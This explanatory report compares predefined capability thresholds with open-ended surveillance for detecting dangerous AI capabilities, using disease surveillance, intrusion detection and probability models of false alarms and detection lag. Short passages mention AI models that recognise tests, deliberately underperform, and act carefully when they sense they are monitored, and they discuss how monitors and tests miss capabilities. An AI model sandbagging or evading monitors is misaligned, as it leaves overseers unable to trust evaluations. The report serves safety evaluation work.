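# Fixed Capability Thresholds and Open-Ended Surveillance as Ways to Detect Dangerous AI Capabilities

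## Two ways of looking for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is something an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do that could lead to harm on a very large scale, either because a person misuses the model or because the model acts against its developers' intentions. Standard examples are breaking into well-defended computer networks and guiding an amateur through the production of a biological weapon. There are two broad ways to look for such capabilities. In the first, a developer or regulator names a capability in advance, decides what must happen if a model has it, and tests each new model for it. A capability used this way is called a tripwire, or capability threshold. In the second, called open-ended surveillance, analysts continuously monitor how models behave, how people use them and what goes wrong, and investigate anything unusual without a complete list of what they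 might find.

### Why anyone has to look

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested) and self-proliferation (its ability to escape and copy itself). The list leaves out skills such as browsing the internet, which help with nearly everything, harmful or not. The paper defines "extreme" harm as roughly tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also describes the list as non-exhaustive.

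Developers do not choose most of these capabilities. A model learns its skills in training, and new ones often surprise its developers, so a company can unintentionally build a model that is good at designing weapons. Someone has to check for such capabilities, and checking earlier leaves more options. During training, a developer can pause or change course. Once the model is finished, a thief could copy its weights (the learned numbers that make it up) and undo its safety training. Release exposes the model to far more people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, points out that no one can recall a model's weights once the developer publishes them. An early policy paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), therefore asked developers to assess models for dangerous capabilities during training and immediately after it.

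Dangerous capabilities can appear after a model's release, as users discover new applications and ways of prompting it, and developers retrain it or connect it to new tools. Shevlane and colleagues therefore wanted evaluation to continue for as long as a model is in use.

### Tripwires

Holden Karnofsky gave the fullest early statement of the tripwire approach in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The primer describes an if-then commitment, a promise that a developer can make in advance: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place". Capability X is the tripwire. If a model has it and the mitigations are not ready, the developer delays deployment or further development until they are.

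The primer's worked example is the risk that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical and biological weapons, allowing many more people to produce and deploy them. The tripwire is the ability to interactively advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A developer whose model can do this may offer it only in settings where even a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and must store the weights so securely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model, or even keep it. The example was hypothetical in 2024, but by 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models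 would give novices meaningful help.

To test whether a model had reached the tripwire, experimenters would ideally give determined non-experts basic equipment and the model, ask them to build the weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, since it would produce weapons. Researchers can approximate it with laboratory tasks of similar difficulty that use a harmless pathogen, but such studies are slow and expensive. Most tests in use when Karnofsky wrote were much simpler, such as sets of questions on biology and chemistry.

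A model that does badly on a simple test, such as textbook questions, is unlikely to make a good weapons adviser, but a model that does well may or may not be one. For models that do well, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run and use, such as having the model walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passes may still be harmless in practice, but there is no practical way left to show that, so the developer should act as if the danger were real. Developers can also build in a buffer by requiring the mitigations once tests suggest that the capability is near.

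Not every worrying skill qualifies as a tripwire. Karnofsky asked for a plausible route to harm, very high potential damage, mitigations hard enough to need advance preparation, a description precise enough to guide a limit eval, and some prospect that the capability will arrive fairly soon. Six candidates survived:

- advising a non-expert on a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction
- helping a moderately resourced state to far more damaging weapons of that kind
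- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective
- greatly strengthening such a state's cyber operations
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software vulnerabilities
- automating or greatly accelerating AI research itself

Some harms are deliberately excluded from the criteria. Large-scale fraud might be one of them, because early incidents could prompt banks to improve their defences before the losses became catastrophic. This reasoning rests on the unstated assumption that someone notices the early incidents.

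The if-then form is attractive because it requires less foresight than most planning. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) credits it with settling who acts and how without predicting when. People who expect a capability next year can sign the same commitment as people who think it will never arrive. They still have to agree on which capability to name, a step that open-ended surveillance is meant to avoid.

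### Open-ended surveillance

Open-ended surveillance can draw on three kinds of data. The most direct is model behaviour: the text a model produces, the actions it takes when it has access to tools, and anything odd that testers provoke when they explore it without a fixed script. Usage data cover what users ask for and how their requests change over time. Incident reports describe cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did.

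These sources become available at different times. Developers can observe behaviour while a model is still in training, but usage data exist only once people use the model, and incident reports only after an incident. Availability also depends on who runs the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests and answers, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without being monitored. For such models, incident reports may be most of what outsiders have.

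The three sources share a method. Analysts establish a baseline, meaning the expected level and variation of a signal under normal conditions, and investigate departures from it. They do not need to know beforehand what a departure will mean.

### The parallel with disease

Public-health departments have worked this way for about three decades. They use syndromic surveillance, the monitoring of early signs of illness, such as symptoms and emergency visits, before any diagnosis is confirmed. *Emergency department syndromic surveillance systems*, a systematic review, dates the earliest systems to the mid-1990s.

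Suppose a city's emergency departments see about 50 people with a fever on a normal Tuesday, and this Tuesday they see 80. No laboratory has reported anything, and no doctor has seen enough of the patients to be alarmed. But nurses have recorded each patient's complaint, and the hospitals have sent the records to the health department, where software compares the count with the baseline and raises a signal. An epidemiologist then has to find out whether the cause is influenza, a heatwave, a coding error or something new. According to *About NSSP*, a description of the national programme run by the CDC, the US public-health agency, 85 percent of the country's emergency departments take part, and they often report within 24 hours.

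A laboratory test for influenza, by contrast, detects a disease that somebody has already named, using criteria for a positive result that were set in advance. The result identifies the cause and the patient, which a fever count cannot do. *Syndromic Surveillance*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that if 55 people arrive where the department expected 50, nobody can tell which five are the excess, so investigators have to look at all 55. But a negative influenza test cannot rule out a virus for which no test exists.

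One laboratory can supply both kinds of evidence. Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues, in *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, note that a laboratory's confirmed results feed traditional disease reporting, while a surge in test orders from doctors can be an early indicator, whatever the results later show. A set of AI tripwires has the same structure as traditional disease reporting, which Getsova and Rangelova (2026), in *Syndromic Surveillance*, call indicator-based surveillance. They describe its core as a predefined list of diseases with standard case definitions.

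### How to score a detector

The same measures apply to both approaches. In a hypothetical example, a detector examines 1,000 cases, which could be weeks of emergency-department data or AI models under test. Twenty contain a real event (an outbreak or a dangerous capability) and 980 do not.

| | Real event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| No alarm | 4 | 931 | 935 |
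| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

**Sensitivity** is the share of real events that the detector catches: 16 of 20, or 80 percent. **Specificity** is the share of event-free cases in which it raises no alarm: 931 of 980, or 95 percent. The **false alarm rate** is the share of event-free cases in which it does raise an alarm: 49 of 980, or 5 percent. Analysts can also state this rate per day, and the unit affects how tolerable it sounds. The article in Issues in Science and Technology describes a hypothetical network with one system in each of about 3,000 US counties. If each system had one false alarm per thousand days, the country would have about three a day.

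**Positive predictive value** is the share of alarms that correspond to a real event. Here it is 16 of 65, or about 25 percent. The other three-quarters are false alarms, even though the detector classifies 95 percent of event-free cases correctly, because those cases far outnumber the real events.

The table leaves out **detection lag**, the time from the start of an event, or from the moment a capability exists, to its recognition. Buehler and colleagues consider a longer interval, from exposure to the first public-health intervention, and mark the stages between: symptoms begin, the patient does something about them, a hospital records it, the record reaches the health department, software flags it, and somebody investigates. Delays can occur at any stage. For AI, it is harder to tell when the interval begins. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers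 showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it perform much better, though it presumably had the ability all along.

The table also leaves out **coverage**, the share of all dangerous capabilities that a predefined list includes. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because nobody has the full list, but comparing companies reveals some gaps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found cyber-attack thresholds in the policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none in the February 2026 version of the policy of Anthropic, another leading developer. Anthropic continued to test for the capability but made no commitment to act on the result. Coverage limits how many dangerous capabilities even very sensitive tests can find. If tests catch 80 percent of the capabilities on a list, and the list includes half of all dangerous capabilities, the tests find 40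 percent of the total, plus any that testers discover by chance. Open-ended surveillance doesn't depend on a list, but it misses dangers that leave no trace in the data.

### A difference of degree

Surveillance needs thresholds, just as tripwires do. Somebody had to choose the number at which the software that counted 80 fever patients would raise a signal. If the operators of the detector in the table lowered its threshold, they might catch 18 events instead of 16 but get 98 false alarms instead of 49, and the positive predictive value would drop from 25 percent to about 16. Karnofsky's buffer involves the same tradeoff for a tripwire. An earlier trigger reduces the chance of missing the capability but imposes burdensome precautions on more models that turn out not to have it.

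Surveillance also starts with some assumptions about what to look for. Most syndromic systems sort patients into predefined categories, such as respiratory illness, fever or gastrointestinal illness. A department can narrow the categories further. Fever together with a rash is rare and suggests early smallpox, so a monitor tuned to that combination is close to a test for one disease and would miss an attack with a different agent. *Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats* (Nobles, Lall and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that instead learns its categories from the words in patients' recorded complaints. It derives 25 common themes from past records, searches recent records for 25 more that differ from the old ones as much as possible, and tests whether cases are clustering by hospital, hour, age or sex. The system isn't programmed to look for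 a particular illness, but it still scores the clusters and lists them for a human to read, with the highest scores first.

Some AI thresholds also fall between the two approaches. For the automation of AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose measuring the pace of AI progress, establishing its baseline trend, and triggering the threshold when a model breaks that trend. This proposal fixes the domain in advance but uses an anomaly as the trigger.

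The two approaches differ in whether someone specified the danger beforehand, but once people discover an unexpected danger, they can specify it and look for it from then on. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York City in October 2012, epidemiologists reading emergency records by hand noticed the words "methadone", "dialysis" and "oxygen" appearing more often. The storm had closed the clinics where patients normally got these treatments. Nobody had been looking for such cases, but the epidemiologists created a "needs medication" category, and the city could then count them like any others. Shevlane and colleagues recommend that AI developers do the same by monitoring a newly released model for unexpected behaviour and then writing new tests for what they find.

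## What probability theory says about sensitivity, false alarms and delay

The share of a detector's alarms that are true depends heavily on how rare the danger is among the cases it examines. Open-ended surveillance of a popular AI model covers millions of conversations, almost all of them harmless, whereas tripwire tests cover a handful of models, any of which might plausibly be dangerous. Surveillance therefore tends to produce too many false alarms, while missed dangers are the bigger worry with tripwires.

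### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose people hold 10 million sessions a day with a model, and in 10 of them the model shows a dangerous capability that nobody has seen before. A monitor with 90 percent sensitivity and a 0.1 percent false alarm rate checks every session. On an average day it raises 9 true alarms (90 percent of 10) and about 10,000 false ones (0.1 percent of the other 9,999,990). Its positive predictive value is 9 in 10,009, or 0.09 percent, so an analyst has to read about 1,100 alarms for each real case.

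Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general result. Let π be the base rate (the share of cases that contain a real event), s the sensitivity and q the false alarm rate. Then:

positive predictive value = πs / (πs + (1 − π)q)

Half the alarms are true when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which happens when q = πs / (1 − π). In the example, that is a false alarm rate of 0.00009 percent, or 9 per 10 million sessions. The monitor's actual rate is about 1,100 times that. Better sensitivity would hardly raise the share of alarms that are true, since a monitor that caught all 10 real cases would still raise 10,000 false alarms.

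The same rule is simpler in terms of odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of danger by s/q, the likelihood ratio. This monitor's ratio is 900, so an alarm turns odds of about 1 to a million into odds of only about 1 to 1,100. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, stresses that this limit applies to every kind of classifier, including human judgment. For at least half the alarms to be true, the likelihood ratio must be at least 99 at a base rate of 1 percent, and at least about a million at a base rate of one in a million.

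Detectors built on language models face the same limit. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well such detectors spot false citations in papers. If 2 percent of citations were false, about 24 of every 25 citations that GPT-5.1 flagged would be genuine.

### The experience of intrusion detection

Computer-security researchers faced this problem decades ago, when they tried to detect break-ins from computer logs. They had two strategies, which correspond closely to tripwires and open-ended surveillance. Signature detection looks for patterns specified in advance as signs of an attack. Anomaly detection treats anything unusual for a given user or machine as suspect.

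*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) calculates what either strategy would need to achieve at a small site with a few dozen users. The site produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about 10 records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With perfect sensitivity and one false alarm per 100,000 events, 66 percent of alarms would be true. With a more realistic sensitivity of 70 percent and the same false-alarm rate, 58 percent would be true. But at one false alarm per 1,000 events, only about 2 percent would be true even with perfect sensitivity, at which point, Axelsson wrote, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would lose faith in an alarm once about half its signals were false.

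The anomaly detectors in the studies that Axelsson reviewed had false alarm rates orders of magnitude above this requirement. The best signature detectors came close to meeting it, but their sensitivity fell sharply on attacks that their designers had not seen. The evidence was thin, because only one report covered anomaly detection with a strong theoretical basis, the main test of signature detectors used simulated traffic, and Axelsson's base rate was an educated guess. Some researchers had proposed combining the two strategies as early as 1988.

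Ten years after Axelsson's article, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why network operators still made so little use of anomaly detectors based on machine learning. Besides false alarms, they pointed out that machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its training examples, while an anomaly detector has to find things that don't. A person also has to work out whether each anomaly matters, a problem they called the semantic gap.

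### Replies to the base-rate argument

The usual remedy is to review alarms in stages, with a fast check for everything and slower ones for what remains. Suppose a slower automated check examines the 10,009 alarms from the example, with 90 percent sensitivity and a 1 percent false alarm rate. It passes on about 8 real cases and 100 false ones. If human reviewers then have 95 percent sensitivity and the same 1 percent false alarm rate, they confirm 7.7 real cases and 1 false one on an average day. Nearly nine in ten final alarms are true, and overall sensitivity falls only from 90 to 77 percent.

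This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that errors at different stages are independent. If the first monitor wrongly flags a harmless session, such as a biology teacher's questions about pathogens, the next may well flag it too. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes a variant in which software decides the clear cases and people review only those that score between two thresholds. The operator sets the thresholds to get the best results from a fixed amount of human review.

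In practice, the review budget is often set before the false alarm rate. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that a company's capacity to review alarms determines the false alarm rate it can tolerate, and that most flagged traffic is harmless when misuse is rare. A team that can read 200 alarms a day from 10 million sessions needs a false alarm rate of about 0.002 percent.

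Tightening a monitor's threshold to reach that rate can reduce its sensitivity. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a system that flags people who match a certain number of suspicious attributes. As the required number rises, false alarms at first fall steeply while sensitivity stays high. Sensitivity drops too once the required number exceeds the number of attributes that a typical real target has.

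Lower sensitivity may be acceptable when the goal is to detect capabilities. A security officer wants to stop every intrusion, but someone who wants to know whether a model *can* do something needs only one convincing case. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the monitor's sensitivity from 90 to 30 percent. If its misses are independent, it still has a 97 percent chance of catching at least one of the day's 10 relevant sessions. The gain could be large if the same change reduced false alarms to 10 a day, because then 3 of every 13 alarms would be true.

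Another option is to wait for more evidence before responding. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on waiting times, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Waiting makes sense if evidence keeps arriving and the harm in the meantime is small. It would be a poor policy for a capability that could cause a catastrophe in a single use.

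### The same arithmetic for a tripwire

Suppose evaluators test 20 models, 2 of which have a dangerous capability. The test has 70 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, so its false alarm rate is 5 percent. On average, it flags 1.4 of the 2 dangerous models and 0.9 of the 18 others.

| | Session monitor | Tripwire test |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10,000,000 sessions | 20 models |
| Real events | 10 | 2 |
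| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 0.1% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 900 | 14 |
| True alarms | 9 | 1.4 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | 0.9 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.09% | 61% |

The tripwire is a much worse detector by likelihood ratio, but most of its alarms are true because one model in ten is dangerous. Its problem is that it misses an average of 0.6 of the two dangerous models. If the test's errors are independent, there is a 51 percent chance that it misses at least one and a 9 percent chance that it misses both. Even if it caught both, two cases would be too few for evaluators to tell whether its sensitivity was 70 percent or 95 percent.

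### Coverage, and what the two approaches catch together

The 70 percent sensitivity applies only to listed capabilities. If we ignore chance discoveries, overall sensitivity is coverage (the share of dangerous capabilities that are on the list) × test sensitivity. With 60 percent coverage, it is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 percent.

Suppose that open-ended surveillance alone would catch 50 percent of dangerous capabilities. If the two approaches fail independently, both miss a capability with probability 0.58 × 0.5, or 29 percent, so together they catch 71 percent. If their failures are not independent, the combined figure could be anywhere from 50 percent, if surveillance catches everything the tripwires catch, to 92 percent, if the two never catch the same capability.

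The true figure depends largely on which dangers surveillance is good at finding. In each row of the table below, tripwires catch 42 percent of all dangers and surveillance catches 50 percent. The two methods still fail independently within each group, listed and unlisted.

| Surveillance catches | Listed dangers | Unlisted dangers | Both approaches together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly unlisted dangers | 30% | 80% | 79% |
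| Both equally well | 50% | 50% | 71% |
| Mostly listed dangers | 70% | 20% | 63% |

A monitoring team that spends its time on the categories in its company's tripwire policy is in the bottom row. It may have an excellent record and still catch little that the tests miss. Both approaches could also fail for the same reason. For example, a model that recognises tests and deliberately underperforms on them might behave just as carefully when it detects that someone is monitoring its use.

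### When to raise an alarm

Whether a small probability of danger justifies an alarm depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, given the evidence, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. An alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, because it is a mistake only if there is no danger. Silence has an expected cost of pM. The alarm is the cheaper choice when:

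p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a probability above 1 percent that the capability is present is enough to justify an alarm. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* analyses such decisions and shows how to avoid assigning contradictory penalties to mistakes. Ulvila and Gaffney's *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (2003) applies expected cost to security. It chooses the best setting for one detector or a pair, based on how bad each kind of mistake is and the prior probability of an attack.

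Under this rule, the session monitor looks better than its positive predictive value suggests. Reading one of its alarms is worthwhile if missing a case would be more than about 1,100 times as bad as spending ten minutes on a review. That is equivalent to about 185 hours of an analyst's time, which is little to spend on learning that a model can help someone build a weapon. Reading all 10,009 alarms, however, would take more than 200 full-time analysts. Missing one session also matters much less if another reveals the same capability an hour later.

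A false alarm from a tripwire can delay a product by months, so F, the harm from a false alarm, is much larger. In the example with 20 models, a model that fails the test has a 61 percent chance of being dangerous and a model that passes has a 3.4 percent chance. The result should therefore change the developer's decision only if a miss does between about 0.6 and 28 times as much harm as a false alarm. Above that range, the developer should take precautions even with a model that passes. This is one way to understand the decision some developers made in 2025 to add safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

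The rule doesn't specify whose losses to count. A false alarm mostly harms the developer, while a catastrophic miss mostly harms the public, so a developer that considers only its own losses will set the alarm threshold too high.

### How long detection takes

When evaluators repeat a test at regular intervals, the average lag between a model crossing the threshold and the test detecting it is half the interval, as long as crossings are evenly spread over time and the test never misses. Tests every six months give an average lag of three months and a maximum of six. If each test has sensitivity s and errors are independent from one test to the next, the average lag rises to the interval multiplied by (1/s − 1/2). For a six-month interval and 70 percent sensitivity, that is 5.6 months. If the test misses a capability for a lasting reason, such as a poor prompt that evaluators use every time,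 repeating it doesn't help.

Some capabilities can grow substantially in three months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. At that rate, task length grows by 56 percent in three months and by 142 percent in six. Two later models exceeded the trend.

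Threshold crossings are unevenly spread over time. Many come with a new model, so a test before each release can catch them with almost no delay. But AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and only the later version completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before. A developer that tests only once per named model could miss such a change.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, accepts that nobody can run evaluations constantly. Developers compensate with a buffer of the kind Karnofsky described, measured in months or in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). The buffer has to cover the growth between two tests plus the time needed to prepare a response.

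Surveillance has a different kind of lag, because weak signals take time to add up. Suppose a monitor normally counts b suspicious sessions a day, with random variation of about √b, and a new capability adds e more a day. Over n days the excess grows to ne, while the random variation grows only to about √(nb). The excess reaches three standard deviations, a common cutoff for an anomaly, after about 9b/e² days. If b is 100, an excess of 10 sessions a day takes about 9 days to detect, and halving the excess to 5 quadruples the delay to 36 days.

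For the session monitor, with a baseline of 10,000 false alarms a day and an excess of 9, the formula gives a detection delay of 1,111 days, or about three years. This assumes that the excess never grows. If use of the capability doubled every week, a single day's count would stand out after about five weeks. The formula also assumes a stable baseline, which real data rarely have. The algorithms that epidemiologists use to detect outbreaks are largely attempts to deal with unstable baselines.

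Analysts can detect a new danger much sooner by reading alarms than by counting them. If they read a random 200 of the 10,009 alarms each day, they find a real case after about six days on average. That is encouraging for a monitor with a positive predictive value of 0.09 percent, but it depends on the analysts recognising a new danger when they see one, so Sommer and Paxson's semantic gap is a problem here too.

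### A formal model of dangerous-capability testing

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, combined sensitivity and lag in one model of tripwire testing. It rests on three main assumptions:

- Danger lies on a single scale, and every test has a place on it according to the severity of the danger it can detect.
- Each part of the scale has a detection rate, r, which is higher where tests are more numerous or more sensitive.
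- Evaluators estimate a model's danger as the highest level that any test has detected.

The model also leaves out false positives, so the estimate can never exceed the truth. If the true danger is y, the probability that the estimate is no higher than some lower level x is:

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y

The estimate stays at or below x only if every test between x and y detects nothing. If the detection rate is a constant k, the chance of having missed a threshold is exp(−kd) once the true danger is d units past it. The average gap between the estimate and the truth settles at 1/k, so doubling the detection rate halves the gap.

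Bova and colleagues ran the model on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5 and danger rising by one unit per time step. They compared strong testing with testing a quarter as sensitive. Their published figures correspond to detection rates of 2 for the strong testing and 0.5 for the weaker testing.

| Set-up | Strong testing | Weak testing |
|---|---|---|
| Same detection rate throughout | average lag 0.5 | average lag 1.5, just under 10% missed |
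| Rate drops to 0.1 above level 6 | average lag just under 0.5, about 10% missed | average lag 1.27, about 40% missed |
| Threshold moved into the poorly tested range | over 80% missed | over 80% missed |

The average lags include only the crossings that testers eventually detect. In the weak scenario, the average lag falls from 1.5 to 1.27 when testing above level 6 nearly stops, because the crossings that would have taken longest to detect are now missed. A comparison of detectors by average lag should therefore include how many events each one missed.

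The paper identifies two failure modes in these simulations. In the first, the estimate of danger is biased and falls further below the truth as models move into a range with few tests. The second is a long lag in noticing that a model has crossed a threshold, which happens when evaluators concentrate their tests below the threshold. Moving the tests above the threshold does not solve both problems. In a simulation with the tests moved above the threshold but few in the range just past it, the lag grew by about one time step, and evaluators had little idea of how danger was growing until models were already past the threshold.

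AISI found that Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in its test set on every attempt, even under a tight limit on how much text the model could process. The set could therefore no longer measure the upper limit of the model's ability.

The paper considers competition as one cause of failure. In its simulation, developers invest heavily in tests at first, then cut back as commercial pressure rises. The estimates are accurate for a while, but their bias grows quickly just past the threshold, when everyone is used to trusting them. The paper also lists failures of response, such as evaluators dismissing an early warning as a false positive and then designing new tests to justify the dismissal.

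The paper mainly recommends splitting a fixed testing budget between the current frontier and more severe dangers. Testers who look only slightly ahead of current models base each forecast on estimates that are already too low, so their errors accumulate. If they test only at a distant threshold, they see no trend approaching it and may relax. The paper also recommends starting early, because testers who start late must build the same tests in less time and with less knowledge of where to place them. When results look reassuring, it recommends running new tests near the threshold, after first registering what evaluators would expect to see if their estimates were right and if they were too low.

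These conclusions are qualitative. Bova and colleagues left a full case study to future work, and used published evaluations by two testing organisations, Apollo Research and METR, to illustrate how hard it is to infer detection rates from real results. They also expected some of their assumptions to fail in practice. An especially doubtful one is that a model's chance of passing the easier tests doesn't depend on whether it failed the harder ones. The probability of a miss shrinks so quickly as tests accumulate because of this assumption. If a model deliberately underperforms, or evaluators use the same poor prompt throughout, the tests miss the capability together and adding more of them achieves little. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025), which uses game theory to model AI systems that may behave differently under test, warns against reading too much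 into simplified models of this kind, including its own.

### Does danger lie on one scale?

Studies of ordinary benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) give some support to the single scale. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on 10 benchmarks and found that one underlying factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reduces each model's ability to one number that predicts benchmark scores well, but also says that one number cannot fully describe what a model can do. For instance, some models are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

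Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found mixed evidence on whether 12 benchmarks measure one capability or several. A single component accounted for 79 percent of the variation among the 96 model configurations with complete scores, and the standard statistical rule supported keeping only one factor. But when Zhu hid one benchmark and predicted its scores from the others, using several factors worked slightly better than using one. This was true for linear methods, which were the most accurate, but not for methods based on decision trees, where one factor worked better.

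Even when one number explains 79 percent of the variation in models' scores, the typical error in predicting a model's score is still about 45 percent of the typical difference between models. Benchmarks also agree partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. A general scale can therefore easily separate a 2023 model from a 2026 model but give little warning that the latest model is unusually good at a particular dangerous task.

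The general factor may also be weakening. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the factor explained 92 percent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among models released from September 2024, when developers began to specialise in step-by-step reasoning. The first group contained only eight models and the second only four, so this is weak evidence at most.

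Evidence on dangerous capabilities themselves gives less support to a single scale. *FUSE* (2026), a set of evaluations for biological and chemical risks, rates models separately in the two fields. It finds that general scientific proficiency overstates a model's knowledge of the hazards. Accuracy was up to 16.8 percentage points lower on one specialised subset of questions than on the full set. Abilities can diverge even within hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known software flaws, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. It was unclear whether the model was much better than earlier ones at finding new flaws, because companies had also sharply increased their spending on finding them.

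Testing on several scales would be harder than the formal model implies. Suppose evaluators take a budget that gives a detection rate of 2 on one scale and split it across four independent dangers, for a rate of 0.5 on each. The average gap between estimate and truth rises from half a unit to two units on every scale. By the time all four dangers are five units past their thresholds, there is a 29 percent chance that evaluators have missed at least one. If the whole budget went to a single danger, that chance would be less than one in 20,000. An unlisted danger has a detection rate of zero, so evaluators would never find it just by testing for longer.

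Bova and colleagues left open how to extend the approach to several related scales. This question is important because they expected the greatest risks to come from combinations such as long-term planning with deception. Later formal work has addressed a different problem, predicting the risk in large-scale use from small tests. A behaviour too rare to appear in testing may be almost certain to appear among billions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each of a limited set of queries is to elicit a harmful behaviour, then uses extreme-value statistics, the mathematics of rare maxima, to forecast the risk over many more queries. This works only if future queries resemble those in the sample, so the paper suggests updating the forecasts with data from real use as it becomes available.

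## Simulated outbreaks: detection algorithms under controlled test

To measure how sensitive its surveillance system is, a health department has to count the outbreaks the system missed, but nobody keeps a list of those. The outbreaks that worry planners most, such as an anthrax attack on a city, are so rare that there are almost no records to test a system on. One way around this is to score algorithms against epidemiologists' judgment, as *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* did for a mosquito-borne disease. But if the epidemiologists overlooked an outbreak, the scoring treats it as a quiet period.

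The more common solution is to simulate the outbreaks. Researchers take daily counts of patients, add imaginary patients from a chosen date, and run the detection algorithm on the total. The main advantage, as Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017) point out in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, is that the researchers know exactly when each outbreak happened and how large it was. They can therefore measure sensitivity and lag directly, and repeat the experiment thousands of times.

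Some studies simulate the background counts as well as the outbreaks. Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007) used real counts in *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, because nobody knows how well artificial counts reproduce the features that matter. But real counts may include unrecorded outbreaks, so an alarm on a day without simulated patients isn't necessarily false. Jackson and colleagues therefore report an alert rate, the share of days on which an algorithm signals before they add simulated patients. The false alarm rate may be somewhat lower than this.

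### From seven daily counts to an alarm

Before 2001, most outbreak-detection algorithms needed at least five years of past data. After the anthrax letters in autumn 2001, health departments wanted algorithms they could use immediately. The CDC offered three in its Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), called C1, C2 and C3, which need little more than a week of counts.

C1 subtracts the mean of the previous seven days' counts from today's count, divides the result by the standard deviation of those seven counts, and raises an alarm if the answer is above 3. Suppose an emergency department records 20, 22, 18, 21, 19, 23 and 17 patients with a fever over seven days. The mean is 20, and the squared deviations from it add up to 28. The formula in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019) divides this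 sum by one less than the number of days, in this case 6, which gives a variance of 4.67 and a standard deviation of 2.16. The alarm level is 20 + 3 × 2.16, or 26.5, so 27 patients on the eighth day would raise an alarm but 26 would not.

A sudden jump of seven patients is therefore enough. Now suppose that the count rises by two patients a day instead.

| Day | Patients | C1 alarm level | C2 alarm level |
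|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22 | 26.5 | |
| 9 | 24 | 27.2 | |
| 10 | 26 | 28.5 | 26.5 |
| 11 | 28 | 30.8 | 27.2 |
| 12 | 30 | 34.2 | 28.5 |
| 13 | 32 | 37.1 | 30.8 |
| 14 | 34 | 40.9 | 34.2 |

Each day's count joins the baseline the next day and raises both the mean and the standard deviation. By day 14 the department has 70 percent more patients than normal, but the alarm level has risen faster than the count. C1 never signals, however long the rise continues. Once all seven baseline counts lie on a straight line that climbs by d patients a day, today's count is 4d above the mean and the standard deviation is 2.16d, so the statistic is 4/2.16, or 1.85, for any d.

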